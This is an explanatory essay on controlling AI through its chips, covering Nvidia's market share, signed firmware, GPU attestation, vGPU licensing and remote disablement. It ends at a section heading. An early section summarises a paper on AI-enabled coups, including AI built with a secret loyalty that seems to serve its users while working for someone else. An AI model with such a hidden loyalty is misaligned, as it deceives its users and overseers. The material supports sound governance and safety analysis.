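# Control of AI through its chips: shared hardware, firmware, location checks and remote disablement

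## Chips, firmware and the case for spreading AI widely

AI models run on AI accelerators, also called AI chips, which are processors designed for the enormous amount of arithmetic that such models need. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. Nvidia sells most AI chips, and the US government decides through export law which foreign buyers may have the most capable ones. Control of AI through its chips means that the supplier, or the government that regulates it, uses its position to watch, slow, stop or alter AI that belongs to somebody else. The familiar form is refusing to sell, which governments practise openly. It is much less clear what anyone can do to a chip after it has been sold, and this matters for the popular idea in AI policy that AI is safer in many hands than in few.

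### Why many owners might be safer than one

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power. Would-be rulers used to need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, and a coup could fail if enough of them refused. AI that does their jobs removes this obstacle. The paper describes several routes to a coup. A head of state or of a company could deploy AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone with access to the development process could build in a secret loyalty, so that a system appears to serve its users while it works for someone else, and the system could pass this loyalty on to successors it helps build. A small group could also keep the strongest capabilities, such as those in weapons design or hacking, to itself. The paper proposes sharing capabilities with several independent parties as one remedy.

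Diffused AI, meaning AI that many independent parties own and run instead of a few, takes that remedy much further. Suppose every system does what its owner tells it. A plotter's AI then obeys the plotter, but the courts, rival firms and neighbouring states have their own obedient AI, which they can use to notice the plot and resist it. Nobody has to find a trustworthy person to put in charge of everything. Jeremy Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an early case of this type for openness, giving as much weight to empowering society to defend itself as to defending it from above.

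Some heads of AI companies now say similar things. In October 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI told employees that the race for superintelligence might end in three ways. In one of them, according to the headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". According to Huxiu's Chinese-language account, *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), Altman rejected that ending and preferred an international regulator like the one for atomic energy, but said OpenAI could not give up ground to its rivals in the meantime.

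The usual objection to spreading AI widely is that it arms careless and malicious people along with everyone else, and that defenders would have to withstand every kind of attack at once. That worry is serious, but it concerns what the owners would do. A second objection is that even if every owner were sensible and well-meaning, a firm that could access the chips would not need to win them over or tamper with their models to control their AI. The image of melting GPUs comes close to this objection.

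### The shared dependency

A small calculation shows why this could matter so much. Let there be $n$ owners, and let $p$ be the chance that a would-be ruler manages to neutralise any one of them by bribery, threats or hacking. If the owners are independent, the chance of neutralising them all is $p^n$. With 20 owners and even odds for each, that is about one in a million, and every further owner halves it. Now suppose that all 20 use chips from the same supplier, and let $q$ be the chance that somebody gains usable power over all of those chips at once. The chance of neutralising everyone becomes

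$$q + (1-q)\,p^n$$

If $q$ is only 1%, the total is also about 1%, which is about ten thousand times higher than before, and adding owners barely changes it. (The figures are invented to illustrate the pattern.) Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. For example, two backup generators offer little protection if both draw on one fuel tank.

Making AI systems obedient does not prevent this, since a perfectly obedient AI still stops when its chip stops. Stopping twenty AI systems is far less than commanding them, but it may be enough for a plotter whose own AI keeps running. A stronger objection is that $q$ might be close to zero. Whether it is depends on facts about hardware, software and law.

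### From the factory to the model

The owner of an AI system depends on several layers of equipment and software, and different people can change each one after the sale.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The silicon itself, with its circuits and any cryptographic keys inside | Nobody can redraw the circuits; someone with physical access may damage or bypass parts |
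| Firmware | Low-level software that runs on the chip or its circuit board and controls how it starts and operates | The maker writes new versions; the machine's operator normally installs them |
| Driver | Software on the host computer through which programs use the chip | The maker writes most of it; the operator picks the version |
| Server | The machine around the chips, including a small management computer that can switch it on and off remotely | The server's manufacturer supplies updates; the operator administers it |
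| Cloud | The data center and software through which a company rents out its machines | The cloud company |
| Model weights | The numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves | Anyone who holds a copy can change that copy |

Firmware deserves the most attention because it can give the maker influence over a chip after selling it. AI accelerators commonly use signed firmware, which the chip accepts only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature, normally the maker's. This stops criminals from planting their own code, but it also stops owners from replacing the firmware with their own. An owner who distrusts the maker can decline an update, though this leaves the chip somewhat less secure and less compatible with newer software. Only the maker can write a change, but it ordinarily still needs the operator to install it. A backdoor, which is a hidden way to access or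 control a device without its owner's agreement, would remove the need for the operator's cooperation.

Many users of AI own no chips. They rent them from a large cloud company or from a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The provider then makes all the decisions that the table assigns to the operator. A hundred firms with a hundred models may all depend on the same three providers, in addition to any dependence they share on the companies that made the chips.

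### Seeing, stopping, altering, refusing

People who write about "control" of chips often run together four powers that need quite different equipment.

Seeing a chip means learning where it is, who is using it or what kind of work it does. This information can come from telemetry, which is operating data that a machine reports to someone else, or from attestation, which is a cryptographic proof from a chip of its identity and the firmware it is running. Location verification covers any method of checking where a chip is, including inspection, the owner's statement and network signals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use, and finds that cloud companies already record chip-hours, types of accelerator, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. Classifiers using such signals have identified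 AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chip also contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power. But the operator's ability to read these counters doesn't mean that Nvidia or the US government receives the readings, and cloud companies' records don't cover machines that customers keep on their own premises.

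Remote disablement means slowing or stopping a chip from a distance after its sale. The press calls the feature a "kill switch". It could work in two ways. Someone could send the chip a command, but this requires a communication channel, which the owner can cut by unplugging the network cable. Or the chip could depend on an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which it will not run at full speed. Unplugging the cable does not defeat a licence, because the chip slows down if no new permission arrives. Both methods are hardware-enabled mechanisms, features inside or beside a chip that enforce or verify a rule about its use.

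Altering results would be the most insidious power. The chip would appear to work normally while the model running on it gave answers its weights should not produce. In the argument about coups, this would amount to a secret loyalty planted below the model, where an auditor who examined only the weights would find nothing wrong. It also seems by far the hardest power to use effectively, because a chip carries out long series of multiplications and little in them shows which ones belong to an answer worth changing.

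A supplier or government can also refuse to provide new chips, repairs or updates, which requires no special feature in the hardware. Refusal does not disable the installed base, meaning the chips already sold and still in use, which weakens slowly as machines fail and competitors buy better ones. Buyers can also get around it by diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that its export permission does not cover. Ansari points out that export controls presuppose that somebody can check a chip's end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

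### Leverage from information and leverage from denial

Political scientists had drawn a version of this distinction before AI chips became a subject of diplomacy. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how some states can coerce others through economic networks that private companies built for efficiency. They argue that newcomers to a network join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, and other users find it very hard to leave. A government with authority over a hub can then collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

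Farrell and Newman's two main cases are SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT is the messaging service banks use to instruct one another to make payments, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States, acting with its allies, has had both kinds of leverage over it. The US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, when European sanctions required it. The internet looks just as centralised, since about 97% of intercontinental traffic crosses roughly 300 cables and much of the world's data passes through American companies. US agencies exploited this to gather intelligence on a vast scale (a former director of the National Security Agency, Michael Hayden, called it "a home game"), but the United States did not use its position to cut other states off. Farrell and Newman argue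 that this was because it lacked the domestic institutions to make American internet companies impose such exclusions, and because several administrations believed that an open network served the country better.

Chips fit this scheme only in part. A bank has to go back to SWIFT for each payment, but a delivered chip can work for years without contacting its maker. The natural chokepoint is therefore the sale, along with later repairs and updates. The supplier can cut off chips already in use only if someone built in a way to do so, and can monitor them only if they, or software near them, send information back. Altering a chip's results is sabotage, which falls outside both categories and works only as long as the victim trusts the equipment.

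Denying a country technology also tends to become less effective with use. According to Farrell and Newman, when the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government seems to have responded with a major reconsideration of its reliance on foreign chips. In August 2025, Farrell's essay *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, examined the American belief that control of advanced semiconductors would let one country direct the development of AI. He suspected that future technologies are much harder to control than US officials had assumed. But the American strategy relied on withholding chips, so its problems are little guide to what a supplier could do to chips already installed.

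### What survives when a chip stops

A model is a file. With a trillion weights at one byte each it takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary drive, and a careful owner keeps several copies. Whoever stops the chips stops the model from running and may spoil a training run back to its last saved point, but the weights are still there. The owner can load them onto other hardware. (An exception would be an owner whose only copy is encrypted under a key locked inside the dead machine.)

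How reassuring this is depends on what other hardware is available. Moving a model to another maker's chips takes engineering work, since the fastest software is usually written for one family of chips, and the model may run more slowly afterward. A single company that loses its machines might be delayed by days or weeks and might be able to rent others elsewhere. If a whole country or every customer of one supplier loses its machines at once, there may not be enough spare capacity, or most of it may be chips from the same supplier. Farrell and Newman point out that the oil market has so many sellers that no single point controls it. How safe AI owners are from remote disablement depends roughly on how closely the accelerator market resembles the oil market in this respect, and at present the resemblance is weak.

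### Three questions for every case

Claims about controlling AI through its chips are easier to judge when the reader knows whether the capability exists, who has authority over it, and whether anyone has used it.

The literature is often careless about what chip controls can do. Ansari criticizes policy proposals that invoke "hardware kill switches" and on-chip metering without assessing whether anyone can build them, at what cost and against which attackers. Ansari's scale runs from mechanisms that can be deployed now, such as cloud companies' usage records, through those that need engineering or basic research, to pure speculation; an on-chip meter of the kind that treaties would need still requires research and development. Accusations should be assessed in the same way, including China's 2025 complaint about backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip, which was first of all a claim that a capability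 existed.

The ability to act and the authority to act may belong to different parties. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union could direct it only when the member states agreed unanimously on sanctions. Control over chips may be even more divided, because the maker holds the signing key, the operator decides what to install, and a government may or may not have a law that lets it give orders to either.

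How strongly the absence of known cases suggests that a power has not been used depends on how easily its use would be noticed. If someone switched off a data center from abroad, its operators would know within minutes, and the rest of the world probably soon after. So if nobody has reported a shutdown of this kind, it has very likely not happened on any scale. Surveillance is much harder to detect. The public learned how much the National Security Agency was collecting only when a contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed it in 2013, years after the programs began. Altered results might look like ordinary errors, so the absence of known cases is even weaker evidence that no one has tampered with them.

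## How much of the world's AI computing depends on Nvidia

Nvidia's chips provide between three-fifths and two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The lower figure comes from the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The higher one, for the end of 2025, comes from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. So no single company can reach all AI through its chips. But a few very large companies own most of the computing power that doesn't come from Nvidia chips, and a small firm or a government without its own chip design depends on Nvidia much more than its overall share suggests.

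### Chips, computing power and money

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so outsiders have to estimate it. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly reported revenue from computing products, which totaled $111 billion from February to October 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. The results can be checked against figures from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch's method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

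The other designers' output is harder to estimate. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI bases its figures for Google's TPUs on the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from the factory. The Amazon figures rest mainly on one company disclosure about the Trainium2 chip, and the Huawei figures on outside analysts. Most estimates in the database have 90% ranges that extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and Epoch has the least confidence in its Amazon numbers.

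Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. This measure is based on chips' specifications and ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips, which matter a lot when a model is serving users.

The first three columns below come from adding up Epoch AI's table for the third quarter of 2025, the last quarter it covers completely. The fourth uses later figures from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

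| Designer | Chips, Q3 2025 | Spending, Q3 2025 | Computing power, Q3 2025 | Computing power, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 38% | 77% | 61% | 66% |
| Google | 29% | 7% | 20% | 22% |
| Amazon | 21% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| AMD | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Huawei | 7% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

(Amazon's share probably didn't really halve in three months. Epoch's table, which dates from January 2026, credits Amazon with 388,000 H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter, against Voronoi's 221,000, so most of the fall looks like a revised estimate.)

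Nvidia's share varies so much between columns because its chips are more powerful and more expensive. A B300, its best seller that quarter, has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s and cost roughly $43,000, or $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Google paid about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which is nearly as powerful as one H100. Part of this gap is profit, because Nvidia sells to outsiders at a gross margin of around 75%, while Epoch values Google's chips at what Google pays its supplier. Nvidia's share of revenue therefore overstates how much AI runs on its chips, and its share of units understates it. Its share of computing power is the best guide to how much AI would stop if Nvidia's chips stopped working.

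These shares also leave out some chips, because Epoch concentrates on the largest designers. According to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on Nvidia's competitors, around 150 companies are developing more than 200 AI chip designs. Nvidia's true share is probably a little lower than the table suggests, though the missing chips are a small part of the total.

### A concentration index and its blind spots

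Economists often summarise concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. For computing power sold in the fourth quarter of 2025:

$$65.6^2 + 21.6^2 + 5.0^2 + 4.9^2 + 2.9^2 \approx 4{,}800$$

Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about two. The score depends heavily on the measure used. On the third-quarter figures, it is 2,800 by units, 4,300 by computing power and 6,100 by spending.

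In 2025 Google and Amazon installed their chips mainly in their own data centers, so the five designers in the index were not all alternatives open to any buyer. Excluding those two raises Nvidia's fourth-quarter share to 89% and the index to about 8,000. This may explain why Huxiu puts Nvidia at about 90% of the accelerator market, though it doesn't state the basis for that figure.

The index also measures concentration among companies without accounting for the governments that regulate them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American, and together they account for 97% of the computing power in the fourth-quarter figures. Calculated by home country, the index would be about 9,400. For a buyer worried about US export law, moving from Nvidia to AMD or Google changes very little.

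The score also doesn't measure what a supplier can do after a sale. A market for hammers could have the same score as a market for machines that need a weekly password from the manufacturer.

### Who owns the chips already sold

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them Nvidia's. By coincidence, their combined computing power was also about 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of it was running, because chips take time to install. Assuming a lag of one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running. These totals include retired chips, but sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

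According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that pace, about 60% of all AI computing power is less than a year old at any time. If a maker added a control feature to all its new chips, the feature would cover most of the computing power it had ever sold within a year or so of the first shipments, even if older chips could not be changed.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also finds that Google owned the most of any company, thanks to its TPUs. AI companies often use chips they don't own. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies'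 machines. These three developers together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

AI chips are also concentrated geographically. Of all AI computing power since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. The US government can already use its ordinary legal authority to have machines on its own soil switched off, so remote control through the hardware would mainly extend its reach to the 28% abroad.

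Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Export controls evidently didn't end China's reliance on American chip designs, and smuggled chips run the same firmware as legal ones.

### Companies with their own chips, and everyone else

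Google would still have most of its AI computing capacity without Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google bought about 9% of what Nvidia sold to data centers in 2025. At that share, Google would have added around 270,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the fourth quarter, compared with 976,000 from its own TPUs, so Nvidia supplied only about a fifth of its new capacity. Amazon bought a similar amount from Nvidia but made far fewer chips of its own, and by the same calculation Nvidia supplied roughly half of its new capacity. Microsoft and Meta, which accounted for about 21% and 13% of Nvidia's data-center sales, rely mainly on Nvidia.

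Even Google and Amazon keep buying Nvidia chips, partly because they rent machines to other companies and most of those customers want Nvidia's chips. An industry analyst cited by Epoch also claimed that TPU shortages had forced Google to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities.

A university, a ministry or a medium-sized company has fewer options. It can buy chips from Nvidia or AMD, or from Huawei if it is in China, or it can rent computing power. In Epoch's table, AMD's share of the computing power sold fell from 12% in the third quarter of 2024 to 5% a year later, while Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined total rose from 83% to 92%. Nvidia's share of the whole market barely changed because Google's growth made up for AMD's decline, but few small buyers could own a TPU, Google's chip. Renting one from Google replaces dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Google, which both designs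 the chip and operates the machine.

This uneven dependence on Nvidia undermines the argument for Diffused AI, which relies on small, independent owners to keep the powerful in check. If somebody could stop every Nvidia chip at once, those owners would be the most likely to lose their computing power. About a third of the world's AI computing power would keep running, and going by sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, more than 60% of that would be Google's TPUs.

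### The factories behind the designers

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia and its competitors Google, Amazon and AMD. Most of its plants are in Taiwan. Huawei is the main exception. It now relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

TSMC in turn has suppliers that it can't easily replace. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory mounted beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon.

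The main constraint on AI chip production has shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the components used by the four big American designers. In late 2024 and early 2025, the tightest constraint was advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC joins processor and memory into one unit. The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the tightest constraint. The same four companies bought almost all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory now makes up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs. Processors were easier to get, because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity and could outbid phone and PC makers for more.

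Competition for memory and packaging limits how quickly anyone can reduce the world's dependence on Nvidia. Even a rival with an excellent design needs both, and Nvidia's margins let it pay more for them.

TSMC could thus affect more of the world's AI chips than Nvidia could, but only chips that have not been made yet. Computing power is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, so if TSMC stopped production for twelve months, the world would keep nearly all the computing power it has today but end up with under 40% of what it would otherwise have had. ASML, one step further up the supply chain, can reportedly disable its machines remotely, which would stop a factory but not the chips already made there.

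Shared firmware gives Nvidia power over chips already running, since a signed update can change a machine it sold three years ago once the operator installs it. TSMC, which makes the silicon, can't do this because it doesn't hold Nvidia's signing key. A factory could in principle secretly alter circuits during manufacture, but only in chips it had yet to make. The factory is therefore the bigger risk for an owner who needs more chips, and the firmware is the bigger risk for one who needs existing machines to keep working as they do now.

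### Rival chips and the cost of leaving

Nvidia's share of the quarterly output in Epoch's table stayed between 60% and 65% from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, even as rivals produced many more chips. Google's output grew more than sixfold over that period, from 121,000 to 796,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, while Nvidia's grew fourfold from a much higher base. Google gained share almost entirely from Nvidia's other rivals.

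Google's share of the market has probably stayed near a fifth so far in 2026. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents, 2.5 times the figure for a year earlier. But Epoch AI finds that total sales of AI computing power have also been growing about 2.5 times a year.

Google now sells TPUs to others, which may be the more important change. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million of them and that Meta was another big customer. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom has also begun shipping the first chip OpenAI designed for itself. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive expects to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI in 2027 and 3 gigawatts for Meta by the end of 2028. If these plans work out, several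 of the largest AI developers will need Nvidia much less, but they will all share Broadcom as a supplier. None of this capacity is for the small buyers who depend on Nvidia most.

The evidence is mixed for those buyers. Huxiu reports that AMD's data-center revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter, though this also includes ordinary server processors. According to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, smaller rivals were winning over customers even before Huang resigned in November 2026, and his departure will probably help them. But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance spreading from training models to running them for users (inference), which is what many of the start-ups are designing chips for.

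Nvidia's software is one reason its customers stay. Most developers write AI programs with general tools such as PyTorch, which can run on several kinds of chip. But the programs get their speed from small, low-level routines called kernels, which programmers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. To move a large model to other hardware, engineers have to replace or retune the kernels, rework how the chips exchange data, and check that the model still gives the same results.

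There seem to be few good public measurements of how hard it is to switch from Nvidia to other chips, and most of the evidence is indirect. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the AI chips mentioned in research papers, and projects that Nvidia's will make up about 91% of the total in 2026. That share partly reflects researchers' habits, and the largest AI companies reveal little about their hardware in papers. Anthropic's order for a million TPUs suggests that a company with enough good engineers can manage the switch. A city government with two hundred GPUs and a couple of engineers would find it much harder. AI coding agents should make switching easier for both, since it is easy to test a rewritten kernel's accuracy and speed.

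Making it cheaper to switch to other chips would help an owner who plans ahead, but it would not help much if all of Nvidia's chips stopped at once, because replacements would be scarce. The industry's memory is already sold out, and AMD's entire output in the fourth quarter of 2025 was about 8% of Nvidia's.

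## What Nvidia's firmware and drivers control today

The owner of an Nvidia data-center GPU does not need Nvidia's permission to run a model. As far as anyone has shown publicly, an owner with a working driver can disconnect the machine from the internet and keep using it until the hardware wears out. But Nvidia writes and signs the code for the small processors that manage the chip, and the owner cannot replace that code or read most of it. Nvidia's power over a chip it has sold therefore depends mainly on the owner wanting something more from Nvidia, such as new drivers or licences for optional software.

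Much of what outsiders know about how the chip starts up comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia's own papers show the chip's internal processors in diagrams but barely explain them, so the researchers, at IBM and Ohio State University, modified Nvidia's open-source driver code to record its exchanges with an H100, then compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They were studying confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from the people who administer the machine, but the same processors start the chip in ordinary use.

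### From power-on to a running model

The H100 starts in stages, and each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next before letting it run. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small controller inside the GPU, starts first. Its boot code is part of the silicon, so nobody can rewrite it after manufacture. That code checks the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip made by Microchip also checks it.

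The next stage needs the driver. The chip's management processor, which Nvidia calls the GPU System Processor (GSP), sets up the GPU and allocates its resources. The GSP's firmware usually comes inside the driver package on the server's disk. The driver copies it into the server's memory and sends the FSP the firmware's address, along with hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP fetches the first part of the firmware, verifies its signature and starts it. That part loads the rest into the GPU's own memory, verifies it and hands over control. From then on, the driver manages the GPU by sending commands to the GSP. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of these commands.

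To run a model, a program such as PyTorch copies the weights into the GPU's memory through the driver and submits one calculation after another. No step in the sequence the researchers reconstructed involves a message to Nvidia.

Signature checks verify who approved the firmware, but not what it does. If Nvidia signed a version that halved the chip's speed from 1 January, it would pass every check. The GSP's firmware ships with the driver, so an operator who installs a new driver for better performance also gets new management firmware, probably without giving it much thought. Driver releases are therefore the easiest way for Nvidia to change chips it has already sold, although an operator who keeps the old driver also keeps the old firmware.

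Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver, so anyone can read, modify and rebuild it. The GSP firmware and the CUDA libraries remain closed, and using the open driver doesn't remove them. Nvidia's documentation, updated in November 2026, lists the inability to disable the GSP firmware when using the open driver as a known issue.

The chip's control registers, the memory locations through which software reads and changes its settings, are also mostly undocumented. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register block four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the roughly four million reads returned a value. In confidential mode, a firewall hid nearly everything, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and the researchers called on Nvidia to explain what these do. Complex chips normally have many undocumented registers, which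 aren't backdoors in themselves, but nobody outside Nvidia can rule out a hidden control by reading the manual. Ansari considers the H100's counters of arithmetic operations a weak basis for enforcing rules, because Nvidia built them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them.

Anyone who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can stop every GPU in the server by cutting the power, without Nvidia's help. The BMC is a management computer with its own firmware and usually its own network connection, and it works even when the main operating system isn't running. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this kind of shutdown, because it protects the secrecy and integrity of data but doesn't guarantee that the machine stays available.

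### How a GPU proves what it is

Attestation matters most to people who rent. A hospital that puts patient records on a cloud company's GPU may want proof that the chip is genuine and runs unmodified firmware, without having to take the cloud company's word for it. The H100 can supply this proof because Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. Gu and colleagues describe the process in detail:

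1. A verifier, which is a program in the customer's protected virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The chain connects this particular chip's key to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks the signatures along the chain and queries an Nvidia server to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
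3. The GPU sends a report with 64 records, each containing a cryptographic fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a setting. It signs the report with a key that it derives from its built-in secret and from fingerprints of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key.
4. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed reference files for those versions, and compares the fingerprints.
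5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state and send it confidential work.

It is unclear which processor inside the chip does the signing. Nvidia attributed the job to the FSP in a talk, but to another security processor, SEC2, in its patents. Gu and colleagues think the choice of processor makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted part of the chip.

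An owner can check the signatures and compare the fingerprints without Nvidia, but the reference files and the revocation status have to come from Nvidia. Nvidia offers a verifier that runs on the owner's machine, but it still uses Nvidia's cloud services for both, according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. Intel has a verifier that can replace Nvidia's online verification, but it also gets the reference files and certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia argues that reference values are safer outside a customer's own systems, which an attacker may have compromised.

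Nvidia can also decide who uses these services. It announced that from August 15, 2025, customers would need an access key, which they get by opening an Nvidia account. Isolated sites can avoid the live connection by using Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the reference and revocation data on the owner's premises, but access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Nvidia's developer guide also lists a setting that lets its attestation software read reference files from a local folder. An owner who relies on saved copies will not learn about later revocations.

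Revoking a chip's certificate works more like blacklisting the chip than disabling it remotely. After Nvidia revokes a certificate, the verifier reports a failure, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement. The check happens in the verifier, and nothing in the published process sends the chip a command to stop. An owner who runs models on their own hardware and never performs attestation would see no change. A cloud company would be affected, because customers who insist on attestation would refuse to use the machine.

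### Running without Nvidia

Ordinary computing requires neither attestation nor a licence. Rafay, a company that sells software for managing GPU clusters, says standard CUDA programs need no licence when the owner runs them directly on the server or assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine. Some H100 and H200 cards come with a five-year subscription to Nvidia AI Enterprise, a package of software and support, but the cards keep computing after the subscription ends.

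Nvidia also provides licence files and attestation data for isolated networks, which would make little sense if its GPUs stopped working without a connection. Outsiders can't rule out a hidden timer in closed firmware, but such a timer would eventually stop isolated machines, and no owner seems to have reported this.

Some Nvidia software sends messages outside the owner's network. Nvidia's virtual-GPU documentation lists as a known issue that a Windows driver contacts an Nvidia download server. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, also collects data, but only if customers choose to install it. An owner can block both at the firewall.

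An owner loses fairly little by being offline as long as somebody can carry updates in on a disk. Losing access to updates is more serious. The owner would miss security fixes, though an isolated machine is also harder to attack. Compatibility is probably the bigger problem, because new versions of CUDA and PyTorch eventually require newer drivers, and the fastest software for new kinds of model often appears only in those versions. A data center that received its last update in December 2026 could still run that month's models just as well, but it might need its own engineers to adapt later models to its old software. The engineers could write their own kernels and modify the open part of the driver, but they couldn't repair a fault in the GSP's firmware, because only Nvidia can sign it.

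### Virtual GPUs that slow down without a licence

One Nvidia product, the virtual-GPU software vGPU, slows down when it lacks a licence. It lets several virtual machines share one GPU, and each machine has to obtain a licence from a licence server when it starts. According to Nvidia's *Licensing* page, an unlicensed machine runs at full speed for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level. Full performance returns as soon as the machine obtains a licence. A licensed machine that loses contact with the server gets a grace period of seven days by default.

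An earlier version of the rules in Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* was harsher in one respect, because CUDA programs slowed down after 20 minutes without a licence and stopped working after 24 hours.

Nvidia's current licensing system is the closest thing in use today to the proposed operating licences for all AI chips. In Nvidia's sample status readout, the licence expires the following day, so a running machine has to keep renewing it.

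Customers can choose how directly their licensing depends on Nvidia. They can use a licence server hosted by Nvidia, run one in their own data center with no connection to the company, or install a licence file on a single isolated machine. A customer with its own server downloads licence files from Nvidia's website and uploads them by hand. Since release 3.4 of the licensing system, these files have been valid for three years from the download. If Nvidia cut off a customer that used the hosted server, the customer might have about a week at full speed. A customer that ran its own server and had just downloaded a file would have about three years.

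The scheme has a gap as a means of controlling AI because it restricts only the sharing software. An owner who assigns whole GPUs to each job doesn't need that software, and a company training a large model wants whole servers anyway. The scheme would put more pressure on a cloud company that rents out fractions of GPUs to many small customers, and those customers would lose their computing power without having agreed to anything with Nvidia. There seems to be no public case of Nvidia using these licences for anything except collecting payment.

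Even within the product, Nvidia has enforced licences unevenly. The older guide lists several uses, such as running ordinary office applications on a whole GPU, that required a licence only under the contract. The software reported those machines as licensed whether or not anyone had paid.

### The 2021 limiter on cryptocurrency mining

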